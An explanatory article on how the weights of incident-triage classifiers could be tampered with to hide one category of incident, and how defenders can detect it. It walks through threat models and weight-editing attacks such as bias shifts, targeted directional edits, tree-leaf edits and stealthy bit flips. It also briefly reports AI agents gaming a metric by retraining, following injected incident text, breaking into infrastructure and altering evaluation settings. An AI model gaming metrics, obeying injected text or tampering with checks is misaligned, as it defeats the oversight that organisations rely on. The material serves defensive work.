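# Tampering with the weights of an incident-triage classifier, and how to detect systematic miscategorisation

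## What a triage classifier decides, and why its misses go unseen

Many organisations receive more incident reports than their staff can read. Security software flags odd logins, nurses report medication errors, and employees forward emails that look fraudulent. Most of these incidents turn out to be harmless or minor, and triage is the work of picking out the rest. A triage classifier is a machine-learning model that scores incoming incidents, and the scores determine which ones go to a person and which ones the system closes unread.

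The classifier's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone who can change those numbers can change how it sorts some alerts without affecting others. An attacker might want it to dismiss alerts about stolen passwords but handle everything else as before. This is targeted tampering, and it results in systematic miscategorisation, meaning misses concentrated in one kind of incident beyond what the model's ordinary error rate explains. Much of the difficulty in detecting it comes from how triage works even when nobody has tampered with the classifier.

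### One alert, from detector to closure

The security company Sophos runs a triage classifier called AACT for customers whose networks it monitors. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the classifier's design and its first results in live use.

Suppose an employee's account signs in from an unfamiliar place. A detector, a program that monitors login records, matches the sign-in to one of its rules and creates an alert. The alert records the rule, the time, the customer, a preset severity and the "entities" involved, such as the user account. Before the model scores the alert, AACT assigns it a source category based on the detector and rule. If another vendor's product supplies neither, AACT uses the alert's title with any names removed. Six months of Sophos alerts fell into 4,002 source categories.

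Next, feature code turns the alert into a row of numbers. A few describe the alert itself, for instance how many entities it involves. Most describe what human analysts recently did with similar alerts. The central one is a simple fraction:

investigation rate of a category = alerts of that category that analysts put into an investigation ÷ alerts of that category that they resolved

AACT computes the rate over the past day, week and month, both for the individual customer and for all customers together. It computes a similar rate for each entity and keeps the highest. The model's inputs therefore include how analysts treated other alerts with the same internet address, but not the address itself. AACT works this way because an address can be dangerous one week and harmless the next, so a model that had memorised addresses would need constant retraining.

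The model uses the row of numbers to compute a score between 0 and 1 that predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation. If the score falls below a threshold, the system closes the alert before it reaches the analysts' queue. The other alerts enter the queue in order of priority. An analyst investigates or dismisses each one, and AACT adds that decision to the counts it uses to score the next alert.

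Over six months AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. These are the vendor's own figures, but figures from live operation are uncommon. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset had evidence from production or the field.

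The classifier is also the last of several filters. In the two weeks that Sophos' *A needle in a stack of needles* describes, detectors reduced 11.8 trillion recorded events to 2.6 billion alerts. Grouping, suppression rules and filtering by preset severity brought these down to 138,917, and the model then removed another 57,344. So when a kind of incident disappears from the analysts' queue, the model is only one of several possible causes.

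Other fields use similar arrangements. Chen, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation*, trained models on 101,239 reports from a Canadian health system, about 1% of which described severe harm. Their model ranks reports without closing any. In a test on held-back reports, the top 200 contained 77% of the severe cases. Specialists would read from the top for as long as they had time, so a report ranked 5,000th would in effect be closed. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a system Microsoft sells for handling suspicious emails that employees have reported. It resolves the emails it judges harmless so that analysts spend no time on them. The team behind the coding tool Kiro is more cautious with its outage alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage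 Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an AI agent that investigates and writes a brief for the engineer on call, who then decides what to do, so a person at least sees any wrong diagnosis.

### What the weights are, and what lies outside them

AACT's model is a set of gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the category's weekly investigation rate is below 0.05. The answers lead to an end point, or leaf, which holds a number. The model adds the numbers from all its trees and converts the sum *s* to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training adds the trees one after another, each correcting errors the earlier ones left.

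In a toy model with three trees, one alert reaches leaves with values of −0.8, −0.5 and +0.1. These sum to −1.2, which gives a score of 0.23. Changing the −0.8 to +0.8 raises the alert's score to 0.60. The weights of a tree model are these leaf values and the split points, such as the 0.05 in the question.

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple curve to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A score usually depends on a great many weights, so it is much harder to tell which incidents any one weight affects. A fine-tuned language model is a very large neural network that a developer first trained on general text and an organisation then trained further on its own examples. The best model in the hospital study was Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, fine-tuned on incident descriptions and their severity labels.

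Several settings that determine how an incident is handled are separate from the classifier's weights. The threshold is the clearest example. When Turcotte and colleagues tested their model on past alerts with a threshold of 0.5, it missed about 22% of the alerts that analysts had investigated. With the same weights and a more cautious threshold, it missed 1.5% and still removed 34% of the alerts from the queue.

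An untouched weight file is weak evidence that a triage classifier's decisions are unchanged, because those decisions also depend on other parts of the system. The label map is a small table that translates the model's output positions into verdicts, and swapping two of its entries turns every closure into an escalation and every escalation into a closure. Feature code matters just as much. AACT sets a category's investigation rate to zero when the time window contains no resolved alerts of that category, so an edit that renames a category also discards its history. When language-model agents do the triage, the decision also depends heavily on written instructions. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese technology company Baidu that keeps its triage rules in a text document and revises the document when analysts' standards shift.

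### Counting the misses

Take a service that receives 100,000 incidents a month in 50 source categories. Of these, 10,000 deserve escalation. In its healthy state the classifier's month looks like this:

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deserves escalation | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 20,000 | 70,000 | 90,000 |
| Total | 29,800 | 70,200 | 100,000 |

A miss is an incident that deserved escalation and that the system closed or ranked too low. Four measures come out of the table:

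- Recall is the share of deserving incidents that the classifier escalates: 9,800 of 10,000, or 98%.
- The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the remainder: 200 of 10,000, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of escalations that were deserved: 9,800 of 29,800, or 33%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of closures that were right: 70,000 of 70,200, or 99.7%.

Negative predictive value, the last of these, is the least informative, though it sounds the most reassuring. If the misses doubled to 400, it would fall only from 99.7% to 99.4%, because harmless closures far outnumber them. The problem gets worse as real incidents become rarer. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large security operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. A program that closed every alert there would be right about 99.99% of the time.

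People use "false negative rate" to mean either the share of deserving incidents that were closed or the share of closed incidents that were deserving. The 200 misses are 2% by the first measure and less than 0.3% by the second. In AACT's test on public data, the false negative rate and the recall add up to 100%, so the rate is the share of deserving incidents that were missed. The live figure of 1.36% is based on a sample of closed alerts, and the paper does not give the underlying counts.

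In the example, one source category, T, contributes 1,000 incidents a month. Of these, 200 deserve escalation, and the healthy classifier misses 4 of them, the same 2% miss rate as it has overall. Miss rates vary more between real categories. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, the agent missed 14 of 475 true incidents, or 2.9%. It missed 0.7% of password-guessing attacks and 6.0% of incidents caused by misconfigured systems, more than eight times the rate, without any tampering.

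Miss rates differ even more between whole designs. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, to language-model agents built in five common ways. The agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, while their own design, running on the same underlying model, missed 3.1%. A defender can't learn what is normal for category T from published figures and has to establish it from the service's own record, category by category.

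### Why a wrong closure stays unseen

In the example month, staff open 29,800 incidents and find that 20,000 were not worth opening. Nobody opens the 70,200 closed incidents, so the 200 misses among them, about one in 350, go unseen.

The two kinds of error also have unequal consequences. Chen and colleagues at Baidu note that a false alarm the system fails to close stays in the human queue, while a missed threat can leave an intrusion running. So when staff complain, they almost always want the system to close more incidents. If a classifier begins to dismiss one kind of incident, the queue gets a little shorter, which few people would report as a fault.

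Tsegai and colleagues found no sign in their agents' records that the agents took more care before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody revisits a closed alert. The five common designs ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and four of the five had retrieved fewer records when they dismissed. They were also much more likely to dismiss an attack alert when their searches came back empty, although an empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place.

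Some misses do come to light, mostly because a break-in usually sets off several alerts, and if the classifier closes one, another may get through. Sophos gives this as its reason for tolerating a low number of misses. The live results support this. In all but two cases over six months, the security event behind a missed alert also produced alerts that AACT scored correctly. But this defence relies on the misses being scattered. If an attack's alerts all fall in one source category and the model has stopped escalating that category, it will close them all.

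Having people review the closed incidents again is not enough either. In Bono's trial, 167 security analysts sorted reported emails. Microsoft's system had made no mistakes on the emails he was using, so Bono attached a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible justification to ten malicious ones. Analysts who saw the false verdicts missed 46% of those ten emails, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the system.

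Bono takes this as support for letting the system resolve such emails unread, since reviewers mostly agree with it anyway. That is a reasonable argument for saving analysts' time. But the same numbers are also evidence that a reviewer who can see the model's verdict is a poor check on it. This matters for tampering, because a corrupted model would supply false verdicts of this sort.

### How closures return to the model

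A miss can also affect later versions of the classifier. Triage classifiers learn from past decisions, and a closed incident looks like one that was judged harmless. If the next version trains on that record, it learns to repeat the miss, so the damage could continue after the weights that caused it are replaced.

Turcotte and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop and exclude the system's own closures from its training data. This meant discarding 728,834 of the 1,202,868 alerts in their six-month data set, which left 474,034 for training. They also send analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed, so that later versions have some human decisions on such alerts to learn from.

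Cleaning the training data does not protect the live features, which AACT updates within minutes of an analyst's decision. If analysts wrongly dismiss several alerts of one category, that category's investigation rate falls and the model scores the next such alert lower. Customers usually report mislabelled alerts, so the labels are right by the next training run, but by then the model has already used the wrong labels to score new alerts. Both security events that AACT missed altogether began with analysts mislabelling alerts.

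If the model closes every alert in category T for a month, the category's investigation rate falls to zero. This happens whether or not those closures count as resolved alerts. If they count, none of them led to an investigation, and if they don't, the window is empty and AACT sets the rate to zero by default. T then looks like a category that no analyst finds worth investigating, and the category's investigation rate for the individual customer is the feature with the greatest influence on AACT's score. Only alerts that still reach a human, through the sample or by scoring high on other grounds, can raise the rate again.

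The hospital data show a slower version of the loop. Only 2,675 of the 101,239 reports went to the committee that assigns severity, and Chen and colleagues in Toronto counted the remaining 98,564 as not severe. They acknowledge that some severe events may never have reached the committee because of incomplete information or human error, and that the model may partly be learning the hospital's habits of escalation. The same labels are used to grade the model, so if an earlier reviewer overlooked a severe event, the model is marked right for ranking it near the bottom and wrong for ranking it near the top. Chen and colleagues suggest reviewing a sample of the reports that were never escalated to find out how often severe events were overlooked.

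## Draw up the threat model: who could change the model, where, and to what end

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how they could reach it and what they would want from it. For a triage classifier, it lists every place where the weights exist and who or what can write to each place. It then sets out what each of them would gain by changing the classifier's decisions and what they would have to know to succeed. The document can be short. Its main use is to show which places no check covers.

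### List every place where the weights exist

The first place someone could change the model is the training job, the program that turns past incidents into weights. On a long run, it saves checkpoints, partial copies from which it can resume. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes how an insider could alter a recent checkpoint and then force a restart. The job would load the altered weights and continue as normal. Someone who controls the training code doesn't need to edit a checkpoint. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, cites an attack that manipulates the randomness in neural network training and can lower recall on chosen classes.

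The organisation stores finished models in a registry and deploys them from there. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) issued guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries, and updated it in March 2026. The guidance advises keeping a registry of specific versions that someone has verified, tested and approved. Anyone who can write to the registry can replace a file. They can also move the "approved" label to a different version, which takes no knowledge of weights.

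Many models are then converted to the format the serving software reads, and some are quantised, which means their weights are rounded so that the model runs faster and uses less memory. Because quantisation changes most of the weights, the output can't match the approved file byte for byte, so tampering is harder to detect at this step than anywhere else on the list.

The deployment pipeline, a set of scripts and service accounts, copies the model to the servers. Each server keeps a copy on disk and loads it into memory to score incidents. Someone who controls the server can change the copy in memory, as can certain induced memory faults. Large services run several servers, and an attacker may reach only one. Suppose one server in ten has altered weights that would miss 180 of category T's 200 deserving incidents a month if they handled all of them, while the unaltered weights would miss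 4. If the servers share the work evenly, T's misses rise to about 22 a month, which is easy to mistake for a bad month.

How long a change lasts depends on where someone made it. A change in memory disappears at the next restart, and one on the serving disk at the next deployment. A change in the registry lasts until a new version replaces it, and a change to the training code can affect every later version. Early changes also get past the simplest check, a digest comparison, because it only confirms that a file matches the copy used to compute the digest. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that such verification misses anything altered before publication.

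The list should include what later checks depend on: the trusted copy, the known cases with their recorded scores, and the evaluation code. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that comparing live results with a reference data set is useless if someone has corrupted the reference. The Coalition for Secure AI names a related threat, in which someone uses fraudulent evaluation results to get a malicious model promoted. If one account can write to both the registry and the evaluation results, those two places are a single point of failure.

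### Write down who or what can write there

The threat model should be based on permissions read from the storage systems, because organisation charts leave out service accounts, contractors and old credentials. The accounts can then be sorted under four kinds of actor.

**An outside intruder** gets in with stolen credentials or through a software flaw, and wants the classifier to close the alerts that the intrusion sets off. Someone with that much access could more easily switch off a detector, add a suppression rule or raise the threshold, but those settings are short and readable, so staff who check them can see that the system now ignores T. Nobody can see that by reading a weight file, and a check on the detectors finds nothing wrong because they still raise T alerts. Tampering with the weights therefore suits an intruder who means to stay for months, while one who needs only an hour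 will probably change a setting.

**An insider** may not need to break in, because machine-learning engineers and storage administrators often have write access already. Their changes also look like ordinary work in the logs. An employee who is copying customer records might want alerts about large downloads to go unread. A hospital manager might want reports about one ward to rank low. Some insiders only want a shorter queue, and others have a grudge.

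**A supplier** may sell the whole triage service, publish the base model that the organisation fine-tunes, or provide the conversion software. A vendor whose customers pay for shorter queues has some reason to close too many alerts, but secretly hiding one category would risk its business for little return. More plausibly, someone would break into the supplier to reach its customers. A base-model publisher usually won't know a customer's source categories, and fine-tuning may weaken a planted backdoor, but Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning of a network's last layers. A vendor that scores alerts for many customers, as Sophos does, is a more attractive target because one change could hide the same kind of alert from all of them.

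**An AI agent** with write access might retrain the classifier or repair the pipeline, and it could do damage without any hostile motive. If an engineer tells it to reduce needless escalations, it might retrain the model to close everything in a noisy category, because that would improve the number. Outsiders could also act through the agent. Incident reports contain text written by attackers, such as phishing emails, and a language model can follow text in its data as if it were an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this indirect prompt injection. If an agent reads incident text and can also write to the registry, the threat model should treat anyone who can submit an incident as having a possible path to the weights.

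### Separate the four aims

To hide a category, the attacker makes the classifier close incidents that belong to it. In the running example, misses in category T rise from 4 to 180, and total misses rise from 200 to 376. Most people have this aim in mind, but three others cause different damage and change different numbers.

A delayed incident stays in the queue, but far down. Staff in the example receive about 1,000 escalations a day. If they handle them at that rate, a T incident with 3,000 others ahead of it waits about three days, or longer if new arrivals keep being placed above it. A service that counts only wrong closures will still report a recall of 98%. To detect the delay, it has to record how long incidents in each source category wait before a person opens them.

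An intruder could instead flood the queue. If the altered classifier escalates half of the 70,000 harmless incidents that it used to close, the monthly queue grows from 29,800 to 64,800. Staff will notice quickly, but the intruder may need only a day of confusion. They are likely to respond by raising the threshold, which closes more real incidents along with the harmless ones.

An attacker can also divert incidents to the wrong team, such as by sending stolen-password alerts to the printer support team. Changing the weights can do this only if the model predicts a team or an incident type. AACT, the Sophos classifier, outputs a single score, so new weights couldn't redirect its alerts, though new routing rules could. Diversion doesn't lower recall, because a diverted incident still counts as escalated.

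Auditors and suppliers will probably use the official vocabulary, so the threat model should record that as well. The Australian Signals Directorate uses "model poisoning" for malicious modification of a model and distinguishes three forms:

- Availability poisoning degrades the model's performance. Flooding the whole queue belongs here.
- Targeted poisoning adds bias or degrades particular aspects or categories of data. Hiding, delaying or diverting T belongs here.
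- Backdoor poisoning embeds a trigger, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. An attacker could pursue any of the four aims this way, for instance by having the model close T alerts only when they contain a certain phrase.

The guidance maps model poisoning to three identifiers in the NIST taxonomy, which don't match the three forms one to one. NISTAML.011 is model poisoning that damages availability. NISTAML.026 is model poisoning that violates the model's integrity, making its outputs serve the attacker's purpose, and it covers both targeted and backdoor changes. NISTAML.051 is model poisoning through the supply chain. An insider's edit to the weights to hide T therefore falls under .026, with or without a trigger, and the same change shipped by a supplier also falls under .051.

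NIST has a separate entry called "targeted poisoning" (NISTAML.024), which Vassilev and colleagues use for poisoned training data that changes the predictions on a few chosen samples. An organisation that is misled by the name and files an edited weight file under this entry may send its investigators to search the training data.

### Ask what the attacker would have to know

Write access alone is enough to break a classifier. Changing weights at random would probably make it worse at everything, and staff would complain. An attacker would need more knowledge to hide T and little else.

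The attacker has to know how the model's features represent T, which may be far from obvious. Someone who opened AACT's file would find split points on investigation rates, with no branch labelled "stolen passwords". Those features also determine whether any change can separate T from its neighbours. The attacker also needs the threshold, to know how far T's scores must fall, and a supply of T incidents to test the result on.

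Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, and a black-box attacker knows little or nothing. A gray-box attacker is in between, and may know the model and its weights but not the training data. This reasonably describes an intruder who has reached the registry. An engineer on the model team is close to a white-box attacker, and probably also knows which incidents the known-case tests use and when the audit takes place.

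An intruder first has to collect all this by reading feature code, copying the model and pulling old incidents. Those steps leave traces before anyone has changed a weight, so the logs should cover reads as well as writes. Some attacks need very little of this information. For example, an attacker who knows that last year's version was poor at T only has to get it deployed again.

### Tell weight tampering apart from its neighbours

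Category T can also vanish from the queue without anyone editing the weights.

With **poisoned training data**, someone tampers with the training examples, and an unaltered training job then produces harmful weights. The file's digest is correct and the approvals are in order. Vassilev and colleagues describe subpopulation poisoning, which affects a whole group of similar cases and needs a number of poisoned examples proportional to the group's size. An attacker therefore needs relatively few poisoned examples to target a category with 1% of the incidents. They also cite an attack on detectors for industrial control systems, which operators retrain on recent sensor readings. An attacker who imitates faulty readings during retraining can get the detector to accept later attacks as normal.

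An easier version of this attack is possible in a system with live features. An outsider could set off a long run of harmless T alerts, which analysts would rightly dismiss. In a design like AACT's, those dismissals could lower the scores of the real alerts that follow. The outsider would need no access to the organisation's systems beyond the ability to trigger the detector.

**Crafted inputs**, known in the literature as evasion attacks, change the incident rather than the model. For example, a fraudster rewords an email until the classifier closes it. The trusted copy would give that email the same low score. The missed incidents are mostly the attacker's own, and the rest of the category scores as before.

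**A changed threshold** alters the verdicts but not the scores. Raising a single shared threshold closes incidents in many categories at once, which shows up in the totals. If the service keeps a separate threshold for each category, one edited number can hide T completely. The log would then contain T incidents that were closed despite having their usual scores.

Restoring the trusted copy repairs tampered weights, but it doesn't reverse a changed threshold or stop a crafted email. If the approved model was trained on poisoned data, the trusted copy has the same fault.

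### Weigh how much has happened outside the laboratory

Few real attacks are publicly documented. Vassilev and colleagues observe that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because it requires control over training, and they list three real targets. Users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, within 24 hours of its release on Twitter in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, so that the VirusTotal service misclassified that family. The VirusTotal case is the closest to a missing category T. But in all three cases the attackers fed bad examples to a system that kept learning, and nobody edited weights.

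In a recent example of insider interference, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). The company alleges that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024). It sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, which Insurance Journal (2024) called an unusually large claim against an intern. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, gave a figure of $10 million for the damage, but ByteDance called the online reports exaggerated and said that its official projects were unaffected.

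If the allegations are right, the case supports including both insiders and the training job in the threat model. It is weaker evidence for targeted tampering, because the alleged aim was to disrupt a research project, and that kind of attack tends to get noticed.

Suppliers are under attack as well. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the model-sharing platform's production infrastructure, though the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI says that AI agents also altered evaluation settings on its own research systems in July 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate cites 2025 research showing that malicious model files keep appearing on popular sharing platforms, but the danger it describes is hidden code that can run when someone loads the file.

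None of these sources reports a case of someone altering the weights of a triage classifier in live use. This is only weak reassurance, because some cases could have gone unnoticed and organisations have little reason to publish the ones they find.

Laboratory work shows more, although much of it deals with other settings. Most of the model-poisoning attacks that Vassilev and colleagues review are on federated learning, in which many participants train one model together and any of them can send in a bad update. Few triage services train their models this way. The experiments they cite on malware classifiers are more relevant. In those, researchers planted backdoors in several types of model, including gradient-boosted trees like AACT's. They did so through the training data, so the experiments show that such models can hold a backdoor, but not how easily someone could add one by editing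 the model file.

### Fill in the table

In the running example, the attacker wants to hide category T, and the organisation keeps a trusted copy and a signed manifest out of the attacker's reach. Whichever access point the attacker uses, the wrongly closed T incidents remain among the closed incidents, where auditors can find them by sampling. The last column of the table gives the check closest to each access point.

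| Access point | Skill needed | Trace left | Check that would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | High: alter training code or a checkpoint, and know which features mark T | A code change, a rewritten checkpoint or an unexplained restart; lower T scores than in the previous version | Before approval, score the same T incidents with the new and previous versions |
| Model registry | High to edit weights for T; low to substitute an old version that was poor at T | A write or label change in the registry log; a digest that differs from the manifest | Compare the file's digest with the signed manifest |
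| Conversion and quantisation | High: the edit has to survive rounding and pass for it | T scores that shift by more than rounding explains | Repeat the conversion on a separate machine; score T incidents before and after |
| Deployment pipeline | Low to change a version number; high to prepare an edited model | A script change, or a deployment of a version that nobody approved | Compare the version and digest on every server with the approved release |
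| Serving disk | High: administrator rights on the server and an edited model | A new digest on one server, which then disagrees with the others | Recompute the digest whenever a server loads the model |
| Memory | Very high: find and change the right values in a running program | Nothing on disk; T scores that differ from the trusted copy's until the next restart | Send known T cases to each running server and compare the scores with the recorded ones |

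## How a change to the weights can hide one class of incident

To hide category T, an attacker must change the weights so that T's scores fall and the other scores stay roughly the same. Whether such a change exists depends on how the model turns an incident's features into a score. The last layer of a neural network is the simplest case, because it only multiplies and adds.

### The bias moves every score

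The earlier layers turn each incident into a list of numbers, h, which are the features the last layer works with. The last layer takes their weighted sum and adds a constant b, known as the bias:

raw score = w·h + b

The same formula as in a tree model then converts the raw score to an escalation probability, so a raw score of 2.2 gives 0.90. If someone lowers b by 3, the raw score falls to −0.8 and the probability to 0.31, so a service with a threshold of 0.5 closes the incident.

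But b is part of every incident's score, so all the other incidents' scores fall by 3 as well. The service would close every incident that used to have a probability between 0.5 and about 0.95. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would have the same effect, and staff would see the whole queue shrink.

Some models predict the type of incident and have a separate output, with its own bias, for each type. Lowering one of those biases targets a single class. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) points out that the model then predicts that class less often, even if its internal features for the class are largely intact. A triage classifier with a single output has no such bias for T, so an attacker has to change w.

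### Some directions belong mainly to one category

Suppose h has only two features. The first measures general signs of trouble, and the second is high mainly for T, because it responds to a password reset shortly before a sign-in. The weights are 2 and 3, and the bias is −1. Three incidents that deserve escalation all start with a probability of 0.90. Then someone changes the second weight from 3 to 0:

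| Incident | Features | Raw score before | Raw score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From T | 0.1 and 1.0 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| From a similar category | 0.7 and 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| From an unrelated category | 1.45 and 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The T incident's score falls by as much as it did when the bias fell by 3, but the unrelated incident's score hardly changes. In general, if the weights change by Δ, an incident's raw score changes by Δ·h. An attacker who wants to hide T looks for a Δ that makes Δ·h strongly negative for T incidents and close to zero for all others. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and the best direction for Δ usually combines many of them. The second row of the table matters to a defender because scores also tend to fall somewhat for categories that resemble T.

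Research on machine unlearning, which removes something from a trained model without retraining it, for instance to comply with privacy law, gives good evidence of how cleanly this can work. *Deep Unlearning* (Kodge, Saha and Roy, 2023) removed one class from an image model by making its layers less responsive to the directions that set that class apart. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the edited model recognised under 1% of the removed class's images and lost about 1.5% of its accuracy on the rest. In a toy version with two features and four classes, the edited model assigned the removed class's region to the nearest remaining classes.

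In some tests, the method of Hatami and colleagues did even less damage to the other classes. In a common image network trained on 100 classes, accuracy on the removed class fell from 38% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes went from 59.65% to 59.34%. A network trained from scratch without the class scored 59.05% on the others, so the edit did no more visible damage than ordinary retraining. The method did more damage in other tests. When they removed 5% of the classes at once from a small network trained on a harder set of images, accuracy on the remaining classes dropped from 54.78% to 34.68%.

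These results don't carry over directly to triage. The removed class was one of the model's labels, so training had taught the network to separate it from the others. A classifier with one output learns only to separate incidents that deserve escalation from those that don't. T contains both kinds, so the classifier may have no clear direction for T.

A closer comparison is an experiment by Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. They wanted an image classifier to treat snowy roads as ordinary roads. Snow isn't one of the classifier's labels, and it appears in pictures from many classes. They edited one layer using a single doctored picture of a police van, and the classifier got better at recognising several other kinds of vehicle in snow. Of 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, the classifier got only three more wrong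 after the edit. Their purpose was to correct mistakes, but the result suggests that an edit can also change how a model handles a kind of input it has no label for.

### In a tree model, the leaves take the place of a direction

An incident's score in a tree model depends only on the leaves it reaches. Suppose a T incident reaches leaves worth +0.9, +0.8 and +0.5 in three trees. These add up to 2.2, which gives the incident a probability of 0.90. If someone lowers the first two leaves by 1.5 each, the sum falls to −0.8 and the probability to 0.31.

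An incident that reaches neither altered leaf keeps its score. One that started at 0.90 and shares a single altered leaf with T falls to 0.67. The side effects therefore depend on which other incidents reach T's leaves. AACT, the Sophos classifier, mostly splits on how often analysts investigated similar alerts, so T would share leaves with other categories that analysts investigate about as often. Hiding T alone could be difficult in such a model, even for someone who can edit every number in the file.

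If a defender scores the same incidents with the altered model and the trusted copy, most scores will match exactly, and only incidents that reach a few particular leaves will score differently. In a neural network, by contrast, changing one weight usually shifts many scores slightly.

*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes EKiML, a research tool that can plant a rule in a decision tree or random forest by modifying the saved trees. The rule forces a chosen prediction whenever certain features fall within set ranges, which is one way to describe a category of incident. EKiML can also extract planted rules to find out whether someone has attacked a model. *BarkBeetle* (2025) describes how deliberate hardware faults can reveal a decision tree's features and split points. That attack steals the model without changing its predictions, but an attacker with the split points would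 know which leaves T reaches.

### The attacker has two goals to balance

Published attacks of this kind mostly search for new weights that make a sum like this one as small as possible:

(error on T, with "close" as the right answer) + λ × (error on everything else, with the usual answers)

The first part rewards closing T incidents, and the second penalises any other change in behaviour. The number λ sets the weight of the second part. When λ is zero, damage to other categories carries no penalty. A high value protects those categories but may leave some T incidents open. Many attacks also limit how many weights may change.

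The attacker can measure the second part only on incidents they possess. If their sample contains no printer faults, the sum doesn't penalise changes to the scores of printer faults, so those scores can drift. Unexpected shifts in the scores of a rare, unrelated category can therefore be a sign of an attack on T.

Rakin, He and colleagues (2020), in *T-BFA*, showed early on what the second part is worth. They attacked image classifiers by flipping individual bits of the weights in a computer's memory, and they tried three variants:

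- In the N-to-1 attack, the model assigns every image to one class. A triage classifier in this state would close everything, or escalate everything.
- In the 1-to-1 attack, the model assigns one class to another, and the attacker ignores what happens to the rest.
- The stealthy 1-to-1 attack has the same aim but adds the penalty for errors on other classes.

In the best-known result from *T-BFA*, the stealthy variant of the attack flipped 27 of the 88 million bits in an ImageNet classifier. The classifier then assigned every test image of one class to another, while its accuracy fell from 69.23% to 59.35%. The preprint names the two classes as ibex and proboscis monkey, but the journal version (2021) gives the same figures for hen and goose.

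The averages for three networks show how much the penalty helped:

| Network | Accuracy before | After 1-to-1 | After stealthy 1-to-1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 69.23% | 32.13% | 59.48% |
| ResNet-34 | 75.5% | 23.74% | 58.33% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.01% | 1.19% | 33.99% |

Even the attack that was meant to be stealthy lowered accuracy by about 9.9 points. The hidden class supplies 50 of the 50,000 test images, so misclassifying all of them accounts for only 0.1 points. The other 9.8 or so came from mistakes on classes that the attacker wanted to leave alone. Anyone who tested this network on ordinary images would notice the drop.

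The loss of accuracy on other classes varied a great deal between models and classes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the larger of two networks had an accuracy of 91.6% before the attack. After the stealthy attack, its accuracy on the other classes ranged from 48.3% to 90.1%, depending on the pair of classes involved. Rakin and colleagues conclude that bigger networks make the stealthy attack easier because they have more room to satisfy both goals. MobileNet-V2, the smallest network in the table, lost the most accuracy. If this holds for triage, an attacker could hide a category in a large fine-tuned language model with less loss of accuracy than in a small network.

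T-BFA may also understate the danger from an insider or an intruder in the registry. Such an attacker can replace the whole file and change every weight a little, whereas someone flipping bits in memory wants to flip as few as possible. The unlearning experiments also allowed changes to every weight, and in the best of them the other classes lost only a few tenths of a point.

On the two CIFAR-10 networks, every flip in the stealthy attack fell in the last layer. Protecting or checking only that layer would still leave the network open to attack. When Rakin and colleagues put the last layer out of the attacker's reach, all three variants of the attack succeeded with fewer than 30 additional flips.

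### Changing only the biases

Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Incorrect by Construction*, tested how much an attacker could do by changing only the biases of a small network that read handwritten digits. They chose one image of a "1" that the altered network had to read as a "7", and ten other images, one of each digit, that it had to keep reading correctly. Each bias could change by at most 0.25.

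The network read the chosen image of a "1" as a "7". The experiment required only that one mistake, but accuracy on "1"s fell from 97.6% to 73.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4%. If the ten digits are about equally common, the "1"s account for about 2.4 of the 5.6 points lost overall. Much of the rest came from "4"s and "5"s, which each lost more than nine points. Accuracy on "7"s rose from 91.6% to 95.0%.

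In a second version, Papusha and colleagues first rounded the network's numbers to make the search faster. Its accuracy on "1"s was lower than the first version's, at 68.9%, but its overall accuracy was higher, at 89.2%. A team comparing the two modified networks by overall accuracy would have preferred the one that was worse at the targeted digit.

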